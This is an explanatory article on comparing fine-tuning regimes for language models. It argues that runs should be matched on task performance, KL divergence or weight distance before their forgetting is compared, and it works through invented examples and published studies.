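# Matching training runs on task performance before comparing their side effects

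## Why two finished training runs are not directly comparable

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and often train it again on a much smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular job. This second stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights (the numbers inside the neural network) that the model's earlier abilities depend on, so it also tends to cause unwanted changes. A model may get better at chemistry questions but worse at writing code, or it may lose safety behaviour. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B chat, an open model from Meta, which refused 32. After fine-tuning on a general instruction-following dataset, the model refused 16.

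Researchers who compare two ways of fine-tuning often want to know which does less of this damage. Training one model each way and measuring what each has lost once both runs finish gives a misleading answer whenever one model has learned more than the other.

### The parts of a training run

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a few examples (the batch), computes a loss, which is high when the model does badly on them, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, give the simplest form of the rule:

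θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the vector of weights at step t, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply), and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The batch size is the number of examples per step, and an epoch is one pass through the training set.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset supplies the answers, and the loss is low when the model gives each of their tokens a high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL is therefore a form of on-policy training, which means the model trains on what it has just produced.

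Methods also differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small addition to some of them. An adapted layer computes Wx + γBAx instead of Wx, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. For a 768 × 768 matrix, rank 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the original.

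A fine-tuning regime is the combination of method, data, learning rate, batch size and training length. A run is one use of a regime with one seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of new weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the model from some point in the run. A checkpoint's task performance is its score on held-out examples of the task it is being trained on, and its side effects are changes outside that task. The side effect researchers measure most often is forgetting, a drop in abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

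### Learning and forgetting rise together

A model trained with a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) starts from this case and then raises the rate. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, raising the rate increased forgetting and, up to a point, improved the score on the new task. The same happened with both SFT and an on-policy method that learns from the same example answers.

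Kalajdzievski put numbers on the relation. The experiments trained LoRA adapters of six different ranks on Llama 2 7B chat for 260 steps, and measured forgetting as the mismatch (cross-entropy) between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's on encyclopedia text. Against the loss on the fine-tuning data, forgetting fell close to a straight line. For the instruction-following dataset the line was roughly

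forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

so that each further 0.1 off the loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variance there and 97.4% on a set of recent news articles. Adapters with more trainable numbers forgot more, but mainly because they reached a lower loss. Part of this is built into the measure, which counts any departure from the original model, harmful or not.

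Finished runs are hard to compare because the amount of training, meaning how far training has moved the model, is a confound. A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing under study and could produce the result by itself. A regime that trains more gently than another will usually show less forgetting whatever the merits of its method, and a regime that doesn't change the model at all will show none. Joshi and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by avoiding tasks on which the original model was already near its ceiling, because on those tasks a method could seem to preserve old abilities just by learning little.

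The straight line does not hold for every regime, however. Joshi and colleagues also found two SFT settings whose scores on a tool-use task differed by 1.03 percentage points while their retention of older abilities differed by 9.27. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, likewise found that runs with similar task scores can forget different amounts. Comparing regimes is worthwhile because some of the difference in forgetting may remain once the amount learned is the same.

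### An invented example

The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The original model scores 40% on a task. Training then continues under two regimes, A and B, and each run produces four checkpoints. Forgetting is measured in percentage points.

| Steps | A: task accuracy | A: forgetting | B: task accuracy | B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
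| 100 | 60 | 2 | 48 | 1 |
| 200 | 70 | 4 | 56 | 2 |
| 400 | 76 | 9 | 66 | 4 |
| 800 | 78 | 14 | 72 | 6 |

Comparing A and B at the same step count sets a model that has learned more beside one that has learned less. A is more accurate in every row, by 12, 14, 10 and finally 6 points. It has also forgotten more in every row: 2 points against B's 1, then 4 against 2, 9 against 4, and 14 against 6 at step 800, the end of training. A paper with only the last row would probably report that B cuts forgetting by more than half. Including the earlier rows would answer the objection that step 800 is an arbitrary place to stop, but it would not remove the difference in accuracy. When accuracy is held equal instead of steps, the order of the two regimes on forgetting changes.

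### Equal steps, epochs or learning rates do not mean equal progress

Two training runs with the same number of steps can change the model by different amounts if their learning rates differ. Each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so halving the rate roughly halves the distance the weights move.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models (6 million parameters) on English text until the loss reached 3.2, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates until the Spanish loss reached the same value. At low rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps needed was constant. In that range, if one run reaches the target loss in 400 steps, a run at half the rate needs 800, so comparing them at step 400 compares a finished run with one that is halfway through. The learning rate also affected more than speed, since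 lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting at the same final loss, with diminishing returns.

Training steps differ in effect even at the same learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting a single step can cause, which depends on the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. At the same learning rate, the bound is twice as high for a step at a loss of 4 as for one at a loss of 1. A hundred steps on unfamiliar data may therefore change a model much more than a hundred steps on data it already predicts well.

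Training two runs for the same number of epochs does not make them comparable, because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. With 2,000 training examples, one epoch is 125 steps at a batch size of 16 and 32 steps at a batch size of 64. Joshi and colleagues, who fixed training at two epochs, found that smaller batches generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which forgetting became severe. They attributed this to the extra steps.

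Sharing a learning rate, perhaps the most tempting control, does not make two runs comparable, because the same rate affects different methods differently. In LoRA, the rate applies to the matrices A and B, but the change to the layer depends on their product. B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so the first step can change only B. Other adapters start from different values and have different gradients. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights, so a method that starts where the curvature is sharper needs a smaller rate. Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The best rates for LoRA and one variant, PiSSA, differed by a factor of ten, yet the peak accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. At a single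 shared rate, some of the methods would have looked worse than they are. Of the 64 papers on LoRA methods they surveyed, 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate.

### A real case: LoRA and full fine-tuning on BERT

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) tested whether LoRA protects a model from forgetting earlier tasks when it learns several in a row. BERT, an older Google model that researchers use to classify text, learned four tasks in this order: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA), and whether a film review is favourable (SST-2). Some runs used full fine-tuning and others used LoRA at rank 8. Both used three epochs, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16 and the same five seeds.

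Forgetting here means losing abilities the model has just acquired. For each task, it is the accuracy right after training on that task minus the accuracy after training on the later tasks. The average covers only the first three tasks, because no task follows the fourth.

Forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning (12.1 to 25.0 across seeds) and 0.6 points with LoRA (−2.0 to 2.1). A paired t-test gave t(4) = 6.99 and p = 0.002. Yet full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. Pandey acknowledges LoRA's lower accuracy as a tradeoff for its low forgetting.

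The gap in learning is much wider than those five points, because final accuracy mixes what a model learned with what it then lost. The two can be separated with a little arithmetic. If the final average covers all four tasks equally, three of them have dropped by the average forgetting and the last has not dropped at all. Adding back three quarters of the forgetting recovers the average accuracy just after training:

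- full fine-tuning: 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 ≈ 79.4%
- LoRA: 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 ≈ 60.0%

The LoRA models' average accuracy of 60% on two-way choices was no better than always giving the more common answer, even before they had any chance to forget. According to the class counts in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), that strategy scores 52.7% on RTE, 68.4% on MRPC, 69.1% on CoLA and 50.9% on SST-2, for a mean of 60.3%. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives matching baselines of 53% for RTE and 51% for SST-2. The models may have learned something on individual tasks, as their 3.3-point loss on RTE suggests, but they had very little accuracy to lose.

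The shared settings are a likely reason the adapters had barely moved. The learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is customary for full fine-tuning of BERT. In *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a close relative of BERT at the same rank on the same four tasks, using learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 30 to 80 epochs. Pandey's learning rate was 20 to 25 times lower, and the training was at least ten times shorter. On MRPC, where the batch sizes also match, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was 200 times smaller. Hu and colleagues chose their settings for the best accuracy, so these are not the minimum that adapters need, but the gap is large enough to explain why Pandey's changed so little.

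The t-test does not correct for this. It compares the mean difference in forgetting across the five seeds, 19.3 points, with the scatter among the five differences. Even if five seeds are enough for such a test, a large t only makes it implausible that luck with seeds produced the gap. It supports the claim that LoRA *with these settings* forgets less than full fine-tuning *with these settings*. LoRA's low learning comes with its settings, so it recurs with every seed. Using 20 seeds with the same mean and scatter would raise t to about 14 but leave the LoRA models at 60%.

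Repeating the experiment on another model has the same weakness if the recipe stays the same. Pandey's three-seed repeat on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave 24.2 points of forgetting for full fine-tuning and 1.7 for LoRA. The same arithmetic puts accuracy just after training at about 83.0% for full fine-tuning and 60.6% for LoRA. Pandey also froze growing shares of BERT's weights and saw forgetting fall from 13.2 points with 93.0% frozen to 3.1 with 99.5% frozen. Freezing may well preserve features the tasks share, as Pandey suggests, but a model with fewer weights to train may also have learned less, and the table of those results lists no accuracies. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning also made it learn less and forget less.

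One comparison in Pandey's study comes closer to matching methods on how much they learned. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is full fine-tuning with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. At its strongest setting it forgot 15.5 points and finished at 67.0%, which implies about 78.6% just after training, within a point of plain full fine-tuning. Learning less therefore can't explain much of its 4.4-point advantage in forgetting, though this result rests on three runs with different seeds from the main experiment. The equivalent evidence for LoRA would be runs that reach about 79% on the new tasks before their forgetting is measured.

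## Deciding what to hold equal, and what question that answers

Two runs can be equal in steps, in task score or in how far they have moved the model, but seldom in all of these at once. Which one to hold equal depends on what the person making the comparison wants to know:

- What happens if I use each regime as its developers recommend?
- What does each regime cost in side effects for the same benefit?
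- Does the regime matter beyond how far it moved the model?

Matching on steps and matching on accuracy rank the invented regimes A and B in opposite order. After the full 800 steps, A has forgotten 14 points and B 6. At 70% task accuracy, A has forgotten 4 points and B about 5.3, assuming B's forgetting rises linearly between its checkpoints at 66% and 72%. Someone who will run both recipes unchanged needs the first pair of figures, and someone who needs a model that scores 70% needs the second.

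The effect of using each recipe unchanged is a total effect in the sense of Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl expresses it in terms of P(Yₓ = y), the probability that an outcome Y takes the value y when an experimenter sets X to x. In this case, X is the regime with all its settings and Y is the side effect. To estimate the total effect, a researcher runs each regime with several seeds and averages the side effect over every run.

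### The candidates

| Held equal | What the comparison shows | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or tokens | Side effects after a given amount of training data | Someone with a fixed dataset |
| Compute | Side effects for a given bill | Someone with a fixed budget |
| Training loss | Side effects at the same fit to the training data | Someone comparing optimisers or adapters on one dataset |
| Held-out task performance | Side effects for the same benefit | A developer who needs a certain score |
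| Share of the achievable gain | Side effects at the same stage of each regime's learning | Someone pooling results from several tasks |
| KL divergence from the base model | Whether the regime matters beyond the change in outputs | A researcher looking for causes |
| Distance in weight space | Whether the regime matters beyond the change in weights | A researcher testing methods that restrict weight changes |

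Matching runs on the number of steps is misleading when their learning rates or batch sizes differ. Counting tokens removes the dependence on batch size, but token counts are not comparable between SFT and RL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the same mathematics questions with each method. SFT used one worked answer per question, while RL sampled 64 answers per question and marked each one right or wrong. One pass over the questions therefore involved 64 times as many answers in RL, each carrying much less information.

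Giving SFT and RL equal compute is fair to whoever pays for the training, but RL spends a large part of its compute on generating answers. Shenfeld and colleagues note that RL on large models takes too much compute to run easily until it stops improving. A budget that lets SFT finish may therefore stop RL early, and a run stopped early will probably have forgotten little.

Training loss is a reasonable choice when the regimes share both their data and their objective. SFT and RL do not share an objective. In the notation of Shenfeld and colleagues, where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, the two losses are

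SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the supplied answers

RL: −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], with y sampled from the model

The advantage A(x,y) measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question. A loss of 0.5 in one formula does not correspond to any particular loss in the other.

Even within SFT, the loss measures how closely a network matches the supplied answers, which can differ from how well it does the task. Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test case, ParityMNIST, in which a network is shown a handwritten digit and any answer with the same parity (odd or even) is correct. If the training label for every even digit is 0, a network that answers 8 to a picture of a 4 is correct but has a high loss.

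Held-out task performance comes closest to the benefit a user gets. It is a poor measure to match on near the top of its range, where further training barely changes the score but keeps changing the model in other ways. Between steps 400 and 800, regime A's accuracy rises by 2 points, while its forgetting rises from 9 points to 14. A researcher who treats scores within 2 points as equal could therefore report either figure for A's forgetting.

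The share of the achievable gain rescales the score:

share = (score − original score) / (best achievable score − original score)

This helps when tasks leave different amounts of room for improvement, since a gain of 10 points may be nearly all the possible improvement on one task and very little of it on another. But the best achievable score is hard to choose. If each regime has its own maximum, A reaches a share of 1 at 78% and B at 72%, so matching them there repeats the comparison at the end of training. By the same rule, Pandey's LoRA runs on BERT could count as fully trained at 60%. If both regimes start from the same model and use the same maximum, equal shares are the same as equal scores.

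### Distance from the original model

KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities. Write π₀ for the original model and π for the fine-tuned one. For a question x,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Researchers then average over questions, usually from the new task. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the fine-tuned model has almost abandoned an answer that the original favoured. This version is the forward KL. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), swaps the two models and generally has a different value.

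Suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one, and fine-tuning under regimes P and Q gives the following invented probabilities:

| Model | Right answer 1 | Right answer 2 | Wrong answer | Accuracy | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| P, final | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.30 |
| Q, final | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 98% | 1.31 |
| Q, earlier checkpoint | 0.764 | 0.153 | 0.083 | 91.7% | 0.30 |

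P and Q finish with the same accuracy, but Q has moved more than four times as far by this measure because it has nearly dropped a good answer. The reverse KL would be 0.15 for P and 0.73 for Q, so a paper has to state which direction it uses.

A language model has too many possible answers to compute the KL sum exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), another comparison of RL with SFT, used 100 examples from its evaluation set. The choice of text also matters. Matching runs on their KL over the encyclopedia text that Kalajdzievski used to measure forgetting would make the difference in forgetting disappear almost by definition.

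Distance in weight space takes less compute to measure. The simplest version is ‖θ − θ₀‖, the length of the difference between the new weights and the old ones. For LoRA, the distance has to be measured on the product γBA, since doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged. The main weakness is that some directions in weight space affect the model's behaviour a great deal and others hardly at all. On ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sum of absolute weight changes accounted for 34% of the variance in forgetting. A version that counts changes more heavily in parameters important for the earlier task accounted for 58%.

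Counting how many weights changed is even less reliable. RL had seemed to change only a small part of a network, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register very small updates. When they trained in 32-bit precision, performance was the same and no weights were left unchanged.

### Task performance is itself a result of the regime

A researcher chooses the number of steps before training starts, but sees the task score only afterwards. This makes the score a risky thing to match on. The causal graph has these arrows:

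- regime → amount of training
- amount of training → task performance, and amount of training → side effect
- regime → task performance, and regime → side effect, by routes other than the amount of training
- unmeasured cause → task performance, and unmeasured cause → side effect

The unmeasured cause could be an order of examples that happens to help a run learn the task and also preserves its older abilities. Random seeds distribute such orders evenly across the regimes on average, but this no longer holds once the researcher looks only at runs with a certain score.

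Statisticians call the score a post-treatment variable because the treatment (here the regime) affects it. Conditioning on it means selecting runs by their score or including the score as a control in a regression. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the danger with an imaginary civics class for school pupils. The class makes many pupils more interested in politics. Those who remain uninterested after it are mostly the ones least likely ever to vote, often from poorer homes. The uninterested pupils who did not take the class include many who would have become interested if they had. Comparing these two groups could therefore suggest that the class lowers turnout, even if it does not.

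The same thing can happen with training runs. In this invented case, two new regimes, C and D, each train for a fixed length, and half the runs of each are lucky:

| | Lucky runs: score / forgetting | Unlucky runs: score / forgetting | Average: score / forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76 / 4 | 70 / 6 | 73 / 5 |
| D | 70 / 4 | 64 / 6 | 67 / 5 |

At these lengths the regimes forget equally, 5 points on average. A researcher who keeps only the runs that scored 70% ends up with C's unlucky runs and D's lucky ones, and reports 6 points of forgetting for C against 4 for D. In the form that Montgomery and colleagues derive, the comparison estimates

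τ + γ [E(u | C, score = 70) − E(u | D, score = 70)]

Here τ is the regime's true effect on forgetting at these lengths, u is luck (+1 or −1), and γ is the effect of luck on forgetting. With τ = 0 and γ = −1, the result is 0 − 1 × (−1 − 1) = 2 points. The true effect is zero, so this estimate is off by 2 points, and running more seeds would make it more precise without correcting the error.

Montgomery and colleagues also reversed the sign of an effect in real data. They showed a short biography of a Colorado judge to 1,182 people who answered the key question, and told some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. That information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among people who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point ideology scale, it appeared to raise support by 0.26. The mention of Trump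 had made the judge seem more conservative, so those who placed themselves close to her after reading it were more conservative to begin with.

How badly this affects a comparison of training runs depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how strongly the causes of that variation also affect the side effect. If every run of a regime scores within half a point of the others, luck changes the scores very little, so matching cannot select much on it. Finding no significant difference in score between the regimes does not rule out the problem. Montgomery and colleagues point out that such a test cannot establish that the effect on the score is exactly zero, and in fine-tuning nobody would expect it to be.

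### Setting the length so that the average run reaches the level

The remedy is to match the regimes before training the runs to be compared. A researcher uses pilot runs to find the training length at which each regime scores 70% on average, then trains new runs of those lengths with fresh seeds and keeps every one.

Suppose that shortening C lowers its average score to 70% and its forgetting to 4 points, while lengthening D raises its average score to 70% and its forgetting to 6 points. C now forgets 2 points less than D, the opposite of what selecting runs by score suggested. Individual runs will still score above or below 70%, as they should, because these chance differences cancel out in the average. Since training length is part of the regime, the result is again a total effect, now of two regimes that the researcher designed to have the same expected benefit.

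Stopping every run when it first reaches 70% on the task also keeps all the runs, as long as they all get there. Dropping those that never do reintroduces selection among the runs.

Montgomery and colleagues advise experimenters never to condition on post-treatment variables. Paul Rosenbaum is more permissive about observational studies, in which the researcher does not assign the treatment. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984), he allows that adjustment may be advisable when the post-treatment variable is a plausible stand-in for an important earlier variable that nobody observed. It may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to affect much. In either case, he wants researchers to check how far their conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect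 on that variable.

Researchers who train the models themselves have little need for these exceptions, because they can change the training length. Their position is closer to Rosenbaum's when they compare two models that other people have released, with no record of how long each was trained. The task score may then be the best available stand-in for training length, but relying on it weakens the comparison, particularly if the developers published only their best run.

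### What it would mean to fix the score

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, recommend a quantity called the controlled direct effect for researchers who want to rule out a competing explanation. For regimes C and D and an intermediate variable M, it is

CDE(m) = E[Y(C, m) − Y(D, m)]

where Y(C, m) is the side effect that would result from using regime C and *setting* M to the value m. Looking at runs in which M happened to equal m gives the same answer only if nothing unmeasured influences both M and the side effect, which is the assumption that lucky seeds violate.

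When M is task performance, researchers also can't set the score directly. They can only train for fewer steps, lower the learning rate or use less data, and each of these may lead to a different amount of forgetting at the same score. For example, Marek and colleagues found less forgetting at lower learning rates for the same final loss. "C at 70%" is therefore incomplete unless the paper states which setting brought C to 70%.

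### Matching on the thing that carries the effect

In the KL example, regimes P and Q both reached 98% accuracy, with a KL of 0.30 for P and 1.31 for Q. Suppose that forgetting is 4 points per unit of KL in both regimes. At equal accuracy, forgetting is 1.2 points for P and 5.2 for Q, which is an advantage for anyone who needs 98% accuracy. At an equal KL of 0.30, we compare P with Q's earlier checkpoint, and forgetting is 1.2 points for both. P's advantage is then in accuracy, which is 98% for P and 91.7% for Q.

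This happens because KL lies on the causal path from regime to forgetting. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as controlling for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a proxy that descends from such a variable. In the extreme case, which the *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016) calls complete mediation, the outcome depends only on the intermediate variable. Then Y(P, k) = Y(Q, k) for every value k of the KL, and the controlled direct effect is zero however much the regimes differ in practice.

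If P and Q forget equally when matched on KL, that suggests P forgets less because it changes the model's outputs less. It doesn't suggest that the choice between P and Q is unimportant. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL accounts for the difference between RL and SFT, whereas *Retaining by Doing* found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between KL and forgetting. If a difference remains after matching on KL, it could have another cause, but a noisy estimate of KL would also leave some difference even if KL explained the whole effect. Selecting checkpoints by their KL also introduces luck, just as selecting them by score does.

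Papers should therefore report both the matched and unmatched results, with the task score beside every figure for side effects. The unmatched result alone makes B look gentler than A. The matched result at 70% favours A, but doesn't show that A's forgetting more than triples by the end of its recommended training length. With both results, a reader can see that A's extra forgetting comes from training past 70%, and can decide whether the last 8 points of accuracy are worth another 10 points of forgetting.

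## Matching checkpoints along the training curves

A run that trains for 800 steps passes through many lower task scores before it reaches its final one. If the researcher saves checkpoints, they can measure the side effects at each of those scores from a single run. Plotting each checkpoint's side effect against its task score gives a trade-off curve. The researcher can then make a matched comparison by reading the curves of two training regimes at the same score.

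### The procedure

1. Fix the task metric and the matching levels before measuring any side effects. A level can be a rule, such as "the highest score that every run reaches", whose value only emerges later. Someone who has already seen the curves can pick the level that flatters a favoured method.
2. Save checkpoints most densely where the score rises fastest. Regime A gained 20 of its 38 points of accuracy in the first 100 steps, and the table has no checkpoint inside that stretch. A pilot run shows where to put them.
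3. Choose checkpoints on one part of the held-out data and report scores on another. A checkpoint picked for scoring 70% on certain questions was probably a little lucky on those questions. Li and colleagues kept a similar separation when they chose each adapter's learning rate by its task score on a development set and only then compared forgetting.
4. Find the common range. It runs from the original model's score to the lowest of the runs' best scores, which for A and B means from 40% to 72%.
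5. Read the side effect at the matching level in every run, then average over seeds. If a run's score rises past the level, falls and rises again, use the first crossing. If one seed of B had peaked at 69%, the common range would end there, because averaging the remaining seeds at 70% would drop a run on account of its score.
6. Repeat at several levels and report all of them.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs somewhat from the model a shorter run would have produced, because many recipes lower the learning rate gradually to zero. At step 200 of 800 the rate is still high, whereas a 200-step run would have finished at a low one. The curves therefore compare regimes partway through training. For a claim about finished models that score 70%, they are more useful as the pilot, for estimating how long the new runs should be.

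### Reading a curve at a chosen level

The simplest way to match is to take the checkpoint nearest the level, provided it lies within a stated tolerance. This works well when checkpoints are dense, but in the running example they are not. At 70%, A has a checkpoint exactly on the level, and B's nearest is at 72%. With a tolerance of 2 points, it counts as a match, and forgetting is 4 points for A and 6 for B. With a tolerance of 1 point, there is no match. At 60%, B's nearest checkpoint is at 56%. Accepting it would produce a tie at 2 points of forgetting each, but only because B had learned less.

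The error from a loose match is roughly the mismatch in score times the slope of the trade-off curve. Between 76% and 78%, A forgets 2.5 points for every point of accuracy it gains, so even a 1-point tolerance is too wide there.

Published tables sometimes contain models whose task scores closely match by chance. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with many kinds of adapter. Three of the models trained with SFT scored 42.33% on the mathematics tests, up from 35.30%. Their average scores on general tests fell by 4.39 points with orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which multiplies the weights by learned rotations, by 5.31 with LoRA at rank 4, and by 6.72 with DoRA, a LoRA variant. OFT with a larger block size and MiSS, another LoRA variant, both scored 46.93% on mathematics, but OFT lost 2.60 points on the general tests and MiSS lost 14.20. Plain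 LoRA got no higher than 45.37% with SFT, but with RL it also reached 46.93%, and its general score rose by 1.30 points.

When checkpoints are further apart, linear interpolation avoids most of the mismatch. For a level s between two neighbouring checkpoints with scores s₁ and s₂ and forgetting f₁ and f₂,

f(s) = f₁ + (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁) × (f₂ − f₁)

For B at 70%, this is 4 + (70 − 66) / (72 − 66) × (6 − 4) = 5.33. The same calculation at other levels gives:

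| Task accuracy | A: forgetting | B: forgetting | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 72 | 5.67 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 76 | 9 | not reached | none |

A has forgotten less than B at every level the two share, the reverse of the order at the end of training.

At 70% accuracy, A forgets a quarter less than B, but at 72% it forgets only about 6% less. A paper that reported only the 70% row would omit this narrowing. The gap narrows because, just above 70%, A's forgetting rises by 0.83 points per point of accuracy, while B's rises by only 0.33. If both trends continued, the lines would cross at about 72.7%, and B would forget less than A beyond that. But B never reached that accuracy. Its forgetting might rise as steeply near its own ceiling as A's does, or it might be unable to score higher at all. The data support no comparison above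 72%, and the only way to get one is to train B further.

Linear interpolation between checkpoints is also an assumption, and some rows depend on it more than others. If we assume only that forgetting never falls as accuracy rises, B's forgetting at 70% must lie between 4 and 6. A's is measured there, and A does at least as well as B whatever the shape of B's curve. At 72%, B's forgetting is measured at 6, but A's could be anywhere from 4 to 9. The order in that row therefore depends on the interpolation, and another checkpoint of A near 72% would be more useful than a finer calculation.

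With many noisy checkpoints, a fitted curve is better than interpolation, which carries over the noise in the two points it uses. But the curve must have the right shape. A least-squares straight line through A's five checkpoints gives 7.4 points of forgetting at 70%, where the actual measurement is 4. The same kind of line for B gives 5.1, so the fit would put B ahead again, only because A's curve bends. Plotting the checkpoints over the fitted line would reveal the mistake.

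The same curves also show how accuracy compares at a fixed level of forgetting. At 4 points of forgetting, A scores 70% and B 66%; at 6 points, A scores 72.4% and B 72%. This comparison suits someone who can tolerate a certain amount of forgetting and wants the best accuracy within that limit.

### Residuals from a baseline curve

Sometimes a researcher has a single finished model to assess and no training curve for it. Image classification offers a precedent. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied which classifiers cope best with pictures that differ from their training set. Comparing accuracy on the new pictures is not enough, because a classifier that does better on the old pictures tends to do better on the new ones too. They therefore call standard accuracy a confounder. In their example, one model scores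 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

They therefore fitted a baseline curve β to 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a standard accuracy x, β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model would have. The effective robustness of a model f is what remains:

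ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ on the shifted one. They fitted a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln[p / (1 − p)], because accuracies cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a line can. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), a fit to their baseline models, averaged over several shifted tests, has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 80% standard accuracy has a logit of 1.386, so its predicted logit on the shifted tests is 0.76 × 1.386 − 1.49 = −0.436, which is an accuracy of 39%. If it actually scores 45%, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

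For fine-tuning, the baseline curve gives the forgetting expected at a given task score. The residual is the observed forgetting minus that, so it can only be interpreted relative to a particular baseline. Suppose a released model trained under a new regime, E, scores 64% and has forgotten 3 points. B's curve predicts 3.6 points at 64%, so E has forgotten 0.6 less than expected. A's curve predicts 2.8, so relative to A, E has forgotten 0.2 more than expected.

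A finding in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) justifies the method for image classifiers. The paper tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of its test set, after every epoch of training. Training longer moved the models along a single line relating accuracy on the two sets (R² = 0.99), as did changing the hyperparameters or training on a random subset of the data. A model off the line must therefore differ in something other than how much it has learned.

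The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, and averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread. On a set of wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

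Forgetting is a less favourable case. Marek and colleagues' small language models forgot less when trained to the same final loss at lower learning rates, so hyperparameters can move a model off the forgetting curve as well as along it. A baseline curve for forgetting therefore applies only to the settings that produced it, and a residual may reflect the learning rate more than the method.

Matching also depends on the choice of test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the original measure "single-ID" because it controls for accuracy on only one in-distribution test set. If two fine-tuning regimes use different data, a held-out set that more closely resembles one regime's data will make that regime appear to have learned more, and will change which checkpoints the comparison matches.

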